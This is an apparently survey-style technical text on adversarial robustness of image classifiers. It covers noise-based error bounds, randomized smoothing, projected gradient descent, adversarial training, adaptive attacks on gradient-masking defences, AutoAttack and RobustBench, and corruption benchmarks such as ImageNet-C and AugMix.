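How much an attack weakens when it is limited to fewer dimensions depends on how the size of the change is measured. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that the success of standard attacks confined to m of n dimensions rises with ε(m/n)^(1/q), where ε is the attacker's budget and q is 2 for an l2 budget and 1 for an l-infinity budget. Under this formula, an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs ten times the l2 budget, or a hundred times the l-infinity budget, to do as well as one who can use all of them.

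### From an error rate to a distance

If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise determines how far away it is. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image. The part of this noise that points at the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image has. An error occurs when that part exceeds the distance D to the boundary, so the error rate μ is

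μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Take an ImageNet picture with values between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.1, and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n = 0.1 × 388 = 38.8. A classifier that gets 99% of these very grainy pictures right therefore has an error about 167 times closer to the original picture than the typical noisy picture is. A change of length 0.23 is as long as changing a single colour value by 59 brightness steps and leaving the other 150,527 alone.

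Lowering the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Making errors ten thousand times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off so quickly. A tester who runs a thousand noisy copies and sees no errors has therefore learned very little about whether an attack of length 0.5 would work.

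Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

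The formula fits less closely for single images. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, and an attack found a poodle error at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted poodle distance.

### Noisy images and clean images

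Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. In the plane, the circle has the shortest edge of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a similar statement about probability under Gaussian noise. Let E be any set of errors that noise hits with probability μ. Then, for any distance r,

P(a noisy image lies within r of an error) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

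The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. Setting the right-hand side to one half gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error for any classifier.

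They concluded that a non-zero error rate in Gaussian noise "logically implies" that small adversarial perturbations of noisy images exist. The five networks they measured were already close to the theoretical limit, so errors could be moved much farther from the noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors in noise.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) restates this conclusion without the word "noisy", which makes it stronger than the theorem. The theorem concerns errors near noisy images, and a typical noisy image is 38.8 away from the clean one. For example, a classifier might err on exactly those pictures that are more than 38.96 away from the clean image. It would misclassify only about 1% of noisy pictures, because the lengths of noise vectors cluster tightly around 38.8. Half the noisy pictures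 would then be within 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires, but an attacker could not fool the classifier by changing the clean image by less than 38.96.

The argument extends from noisy images to the clean image only if the error set also looks like a half-space from the clean image. Ford and colleagues found that it did for the networks they tested, but this can fail. Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05. Its average loss was lowest just below that noise level and rose again for fainter noise, so the network had partly specialised in images at one distance from the originals. The problem eased when they left half of each training batch without noise.

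Ford and colleagues found a clearer exception with handwritten digits. Adversarial training made a digit classifier robust to small l-infinity changes, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. The robust classifier appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white using a brightness cutoff. A small change to a black pixel doesn't reach the cutoff, but strong noise pushes many pixels across it.

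This exception also limits a quick test they proposed for new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that attackers had since broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If the boundary is roughly flat, a defence that moves it farther away must also reduce errors in noise, so a defence that doesn't reduce them gives good reason for suspicion. The digit classifier would have failed this test even though it was robust to small changes.

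### Turning noise into a guarantee

The same formula can produce a proof of robustness if the noise becomes part of the classifier. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this vote. If the ordinary classifier gives the winning label with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change with an l2 length below

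R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Since p = 1 − μ, this is the same number as −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The proof bounds how quickly a change δ can reduce the winning label's share of the vote. Shifting the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that give the winning label with probability p around the original image, the one that loses votes fastest is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it gives that label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Ford and colleagues used a half-space to approximate a real network, but here it is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

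If σ is 0.25 and the ordinary classifier is right on 97.7% of the noisy copies, the guaranteed radius is 0.5. For an ImageNet picture, the noise then has a typical length of 97, nearly 200 times the guaranteed radius. Networks trained only on clean images do badly on such noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. At that noise level, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. At the time, no other method of certifying robustness had worked at this scale. Guaranteeing larger radii required more noise, which lowered accuracy. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier labelled 44% of clean pictures correctly, and 12% both correctly and with a guaranteed radius of at least 3.

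The guarantee also requires extra computation, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to find a lower bound for p. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies even if every copy gets the right label.

The guarantee covers only the vote. The underlying network may still make errors very close to the image, and the vote may be consistently wrong. The radius is also small by the standards of l-infinity attacks. Changing every number in an ImageNet picture by 8/255 gives a change with an l2 length of 12.2. With a radius of 0.5, an attacker who changes every number equally can move each one by only a third of a brightness step.

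### Fog and blur

All these results depend on the noise treating every direction alike. Gaussian noise changes each number independently, whereas fog changes neighbouring numbers together and blur mixes them. If fog raises every number by ε, a linear classifier's score moves by ε times the plain sum of the weights. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of 1 or −1, the score doesn't move if half the weights are positive. If they are all positive, a uniform rise of 8/255 moves it by about 96, as much as the strongest attack of that size can. Yet the two classifiers have the same error rate in Gaussian noise.

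Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1 and compared it with an ordinarily trained one. The accuracies below are averages over five levels of severity:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% |
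| Low contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% |

Shot noise, the grain of a picture taken in poor light, resembles the training noise, and accuracy on it rose by more than 30 points. Accuracy fell by 19 points in fog and by 33 at low contrast. It rose for one of the two blurs and fell for the other, so knowing that a corruption is a blur isn't enough to predict the effect. Ford and colleagues argue that the two research fields are working on essentially the same problem. Their argument is persuasive for noise that changes each pixel separately, but it needs separate evidence for weather and blur. Adversarial training also lowered this network's accuracy in fog.

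### Does a successful attack predict failure under noise?

Safety engineers sometimes use attacks as a quick substitute for random testing, counting an image as unsafe if an attack on it succeeds. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) examines whether this is justified when the real concern is random noise of the same size.

Rossolini draws random noise with mean κv, where v is the direction of a successful attack, and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, then rescales it to the size of the attack. With κ = 0 this is ordinary random noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The main comparison uses κ = n^(1/4), which is about 20 for ImageNet pictures.

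On 2,000 ImageNet pictures with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a standard network called ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Attack | Success rate | Errors under biased noise |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% |

The fast gradient sign method changes every input value by the full budget in a single step, in the direction given by the gradient. The errors it found had far more errors around them than those found by the 20-step attack, although most researchers regard the single-step method as weak. On a linear classifier with two labels, both attacks would find the same change. The difference between their results therefore comes from bends in the network's decision boundary, where the 20-step attack can find narrow pockets of error. Rossolini's attack averages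 the gradient over noisy changes around the current direction, which steers it towards wider regions of error.

An attack that succeeds on every picture can't show which pictures are vulnerable to noise. Rossolini also tried up to 700,000 random changes on each picture, counting it as a failure if even one fooled the network. The failure rate stayed well below that of the attacks, except at large budgets.

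Even the 17.8% probably overstates the danger from ordinary noise. With κ at 20, about 5% of the noise's length points along the attack direction. The typical figure for unbiased noise in 150,528 dimensions is about 0.26%, so the biased noise is about twenty standard deviations from what chance would typically produce. Rossolini chose this setting as a reference point because it is well within the range where the random part of the noise outweighs the bias. At this setting, the ranking of pictures by risk was still similar to their ranking under plain noise, but the similarity was weakening quickly.

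The network's confidence better predicted which pictures noise would affect. With a weak bias of κ = 5, the pictures with high error rates were mostly those the network had labelled with low probability before any change. Pictures labelled with high confidence largely withstood the noise, including ones that a deliberate attack could still make the network misclassify.

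## How models are defended and tested against attackers

Random testing seldom finds the errors that a deliberate search can, so defenders have to run that search themselves. Most use projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that follows the gradient in repeated small steps. They use it to test finished models and to train models that are harder to attack.

### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

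Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give this rule for each step of an attack with an l-infinity budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, with the weights held fixed. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative, and the step size α sets how far each pixel value moves. If a value has changed by more than the allowed amount, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

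For example, an attack with a budget of 8 brightness steps and a step size of 2 might target an image with just three values, 120, 60 and 200. The permitted ranges are 112 to 128, 52 to 68, and 192 to 208. The attack starts at a random point within them, say 127, 55 and 203. If the slopes there are 0.4, −0.02 and −1.3, the first value goes up by 2 and the others go down by 2, giving 129, 53 and 201. Since 129 is over the limit, the projection reduces it to 128. The attack then computes new slopes at 128, 53 and 201 and takes another step.

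Slopes of −0.02 and −1.3 produce moves of the same size. The budget limits each value separately, so an attacker gains nothing by making smaller changes to the values that matter less.

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss even when a higher one exists. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the attack found maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies only on gradients.

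### Training on the attack

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that make the adversarial risk as small as possible:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Training alternates between the two searches. For each batch of images, it holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to find changes that raise the loss. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

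The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method, allowing large perturbations, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of patterns that method produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered images.

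Adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It also lowers clean accuracy, which was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training for the large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

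Papers on defences rarely compare the clean accuracy of defended models with that of ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models. Those trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had on average 7.6 percentage points lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points lower than the best ordinary model. The ten most robust were still 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The 7.6-point figure may well understate the loss of accuracy, because many of the robust models were trained on millions of extra images that the ordinary ones lacked.

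Some of this loss may be avoidable. A common explanation is that adversarial training produces an overcomplicated decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the training images that the network could be made to misclassify with a tenth of the usual attack budget. Weakening the training attack on those images barely affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening it on the remaining images badly damaged robustness.

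### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack that finds an error proves that the error exists, but an attack that finds none may simply be a poor attack. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, all with a budget of 8 brightness steps:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD images made for an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD images made for a separate, adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
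| Fast gradient sign method on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD on the network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD on the network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Anyone who had stopped at the second row would have thought the problem nearly solved.

A defence can also make the gradient useless without removing any errors. Suppose a classifier multiplies its final scores by 1,000 before turning them into probabilities. The highest score is still the highest, so every image keeps its label, and the same altered images still fool the classifier. But the probability of the chosen label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The computed gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

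Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A PGD attack using the usual loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but the same attack using a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores reduced it to 41.2%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a way round each:

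- The defence may include an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the full model but computes the gradient as if a smooth operation stood in its place. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation.
- The defence may alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs, much as Eykholt and colleagues averaged over photographs when they designed their stickers.
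- The defence may pass the image through a long internal loop, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker reformulates the search so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested new attacks on nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not rely on hidden gradients.

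When a model's gradients are hidden, attacks on it often give results that should be impossible. Many small steps should work at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. If there is no limit on how much an attack can change a picture, it should succeed every time, since it could turn every picture into the same grey square. When a test breaks one of these rules, the attack has failed to search properly, and the measured robust accuracy isn't evidence that the model is robust.

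### A defence built to break the gradient

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed a network to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, the next layer receives 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the next layer instead receives 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0. Such jumps multiply through the layers, so the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away.

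They knew that attackers had beaten earlier defences by replacing a jagged operation with a smooth approximation. They argued that this would fail here because the approximation's errors would build up from layer to layer. They explained that the network could still learn because the jumps are much sparser when the weights change than when the image does. In all their tests, the network was more robust than a conventional one.

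In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, while the defense's designers had used at most 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors only by luck. They then plotted the loss close to an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of 0.1% or less. The slope on a flat stretch was useless, but the average trend over a wider area might still guide the attack, so they estimated that trend at each step from 20,000 random changes to the image.

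After 100 such steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network fell to 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% its designers had reported. Adversarial training alone would have given a much better result, so adding k-winners-take-all made the network worse. This is probably because the jumps also kept the attack used in training from finding the images the network needed to learn from.

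Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including this one. Nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but all thirteen defences proved much weaker than reported.

One defense tried to detect attacks instead of resisting them, by adding random noise to each image and rejecting the image if the network's scores changed too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD tends to make a network unusually confident in the wrong label, which the detector could pick up. So they searched for changes that gave the attacked image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the attacked images.

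Each defence needed its own attack, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack

Automation can still provide a decent minimum. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in their 2020 paper, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly:

- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far.
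- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, and aims in turn at nine wrong labels.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The two APGD attacks instead look for the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

In its simplest form, the DLR loss is

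−(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct label scores 20 and the next two labels score 12 and 4, the loss is −(20 − 12)/(20 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the loss, so inflated scores can no longer mask the gradient.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

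They also tested a k-winners-take-all network, of a different design from the one that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%, and its designers had reported 52.4% under attack:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 18.50% |

FAB did not fool the network on any image, while Square Attack, the only attack that doesn't use gradients, did best. Gradient-based attacks should do better than one without gradients, so this result shows that the defence was hiding its gradients. A later search, which ran Square Attack with 30 restarts and APGD-CE once, lowered the accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack had already shown that the defence was weak, but the accuracy it reported was 2.5 times as high as the later figure.

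### The RobustBench rankings

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers restrict which models can enter, to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail "without truly improving robustness" (*RobustBench*, 2020). A model should generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the three kinds of hidden gradient that Athalye and colleagues described. The organisers make an exception for defences with a provable guarantee.

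They also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 includes these entries:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
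| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on RobustBench. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network after training, would rank first if models were tested with AutoAttack alone. But an attack that replaces the added operation with a smooth one lowers MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Athalye and colleagues had published this technique six years earlier, in 2018.

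For networks without such additions, the AutoAttack figures look fairly reliable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a simpler attack based on a different formulation of the problem gave almost identical results on the top models.

The top of the ranking has not changed for some time. The same model led in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected for a July paper are from 2024.

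At least one result outside the ranking is better. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, whereas most of the top entries use an older design called WideResNet. Its lead of 1.3 points is smaller than the 2.2 points that MeanSparse lost to an adaptive attack, though the transformer contains no special operation for such an attack to exploit.

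### Scaling up

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would close the gap between 74% and 100%. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, which other models had generated to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants they estimated from the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. They let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and better images lowered both.

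The formula showed that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation as the previous leader, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The previous leader had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. The record-setting network needed 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

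Matching human performance by scaling up the same methods looks infeasible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic data.

To investigate the last 10% of accuracy, researchers asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become unrecognisable. In others, the attack had drawn a clear picture of something else, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming that people would label all the remaining test images correctly, human accuracy on the full set would be about 90.5%. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy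 from 73.7% to 79.5%.

This undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter the true label. But the evidence is limited because all three people were members of the research team. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so images optimised to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is much less certain than the finding about invalid images. It extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond the largest network they trained, and it applies to WideResNets. Wu and colleagues did better with a transformer and only 50 million synthetic images, although they trained it for five times as long as the WideResNet they compared it with. One of their smaller transformers had a robust accuracy of 57% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on real images, and 74% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic.

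### Harder image sets

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the top model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66% under the same perturbation budget.

For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger images, RobustBench halves the budget to 4/255. The one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at that budget in 2020 had a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a robust accuracy of 27.6%. The thirty models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy. Their average clean accuracy is 8.5 points below that of ordinary networks of the same design and almost 18 points below that of the best ordinary model, which reaches 91%.

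### Proofs in place of attacks

A certified bound proves that no change within the budget can alter the label, so it doesn't depend on how strong the test attacks are. Besides randomized smoothing, a common method is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network could produce. If every pixel can move by 8/255, we can calculate the lowest and highest possible output for each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed change can alter the prediction. The ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation ignores how the units depend on each other. If two units both output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. Networks trained to keep these ranges narrow can be proved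 robust, but they lose a lot of accuracy. One such network in the CIFAR-10 ranking has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack only reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof misses very few robust images. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The method works much better on handwritten digits, where Croce and Hein cite a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

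### Beyond the tested budget

Robust accuracy is measured at a specific budget and can vary greatly with that budget. Croce and Hein found that one classifier, JEM-10, had a robust accuracy of 48.0% at a budget of 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit classifier held up well at budgets up to the one used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that.

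The result also applies to only one way of measuring distance, as the tests in *Auto-ART* showed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a decade of defences and concludes that adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks, but that its protection does not carry over from one threat model to another.

These tests do not cover stickers and other physical objects. Such objects can change some pixels by far more than 8 steps, but an attacker who places them cannot set every pixel, so robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model will perform against them.

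## How models are trained and tested for corrupted inputs

To test a model on corrupted inputs, the tester applies a fixed list of corruptions to the test images and counts the errors. This requires no attack. A network trained on the same blur and noise used in the test will do well on it, but may still fail on corruptions that aren't on the list, such as glare.

### ImageNet-C

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. It contains 15 corruptions in four groups:

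- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, the scattered wrong-coloured pixels that bit errors can cause
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every picture has 75 altered versions and the whole set has 3.75 million images. A program generates the altered versions and varies the corruption where possible, for example by drawing a new fog cloud for every picture.

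Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to say so clearly. Networks tend to memorise the distortions they train on, and earlier researchers found that training on one type of blur was not enough to make networks robust to other types. Researchers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and may crop and mirror their training images as usual. They can tune a method before the final test on four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

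### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates on corruption c at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

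Suppose a network mislabels 32%, 42%, 52%, 62% and 82% of pictures at the five levels of fog, an average of 54%. AlexNet mislabels an average of 81.9% in fog, so the network's corruption error for fog is 54/81.9, or 66%. If the network also mislabels an average of 32% of pictures with altered brightness, where AlexNet mislabels 56.5%, its corruption error for brightness is 57%. With only these two corruptions, the mean corruption error (mCE) would be about 61%.

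A model's mCE differs from its error rate, though the two are easy to confuse. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but mislabels 60.8% of the images in ImageNet-C. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives the corruptions unequal weight. Cutting a model's error rate by five percentage points lowers its corruption error by 8.8 points for brightness but only 5.4 for impulse noise, because AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of the images with impulse noise.

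A network can improve its mCE by being better at recognising clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its corrupted error rate before dividing by the same difference for AlexNet. ResNet-50 has a clean error rate of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, but its relative mCE is 105%, which means that corruption raises its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's on average.

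The companion test, ImageNet-P, measures whether a model's labels stay the same when a picture changes slightly. Each of its sequences shows a picture changing over more than 30 frames in one of ten ways, such as sliding, tilting or growing brighter. When the picture's scale changed gradually, ResNet-18, a small network, switched its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Researchers have made similar tests from other image collections. CIFAR-10-C uses the CIFAR-10 photographs, Pascal-C and COCO-C test object detection, and Cityscapes-C contains street scenes for driving research. ImageNet-3DCC accounts for depth, so fog can be thicker over distant objects.

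### Adding noise to the training images

The simplest remedy is data augmentation with random noise. Ford and colleagues found that it helped greatly with noise but lowered accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got better results in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch. The results depended heavily on the strength of the noise, and σ = 0.5 worked best for pixel values between 0 and 1.

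Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so the fairer comparison leaves out the noise group and uses the other twelve corruptions, on which accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Ford and colleagues had used a different network, trained it from scratch, and added noise to every image at a randomly chosen strength. Any of these choices could explain their weaker result.

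Rusak and colleagues then trained a second network, the generator, to learn the noise distribution that raises the classifier's loss most, while the classifier trained on random samples from that distribution. The generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can't tailor the noise to each image as projected gradient descent does. On the twelve corruptions other than noise, the method reached 47.7%, only slightly better than well-chosen Gaussian noise. A version that let neighbouring pixels vary together produced flecks resembling snow and did better on the snow corruption.

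### AugMix

Noise is only one kind of variety. AugMix, a method from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combines many simple operations in a new way for every training picture:

1. Make three altered copies of the picture. For each copy, choose one to three operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply them one after another.
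2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. Average the result with the original picture, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Averaging keeps the result close to the original while still giving the network a new image each time. To follow the rule about test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues left out all blurring and noise, and operations that change contrast, brightness, colour or sharpness.

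AugMix also changes the loss. The network labels the original picture and two AugMix versions of it, giving three lists of probabilities, p, p₁ and p₂. The training procedure then penalises disagreement between them:

loss = L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

JS(p; p₁; p₂) = ⅓ [ KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

M is the average of the three lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL(p‖M) is the sum of p·ln(p/M) over all labels, which is zero if p and M are identical and grows the more they differ. Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for one version and 0.3 for the other. The average is 0.7, and the penalty before weighting is 0.19. It would be zero if all three probabilities were 0.9 or all three were 0.3. Because the penalty depends only on consistency, the network still needs the ordinary loss to learn the right answer.

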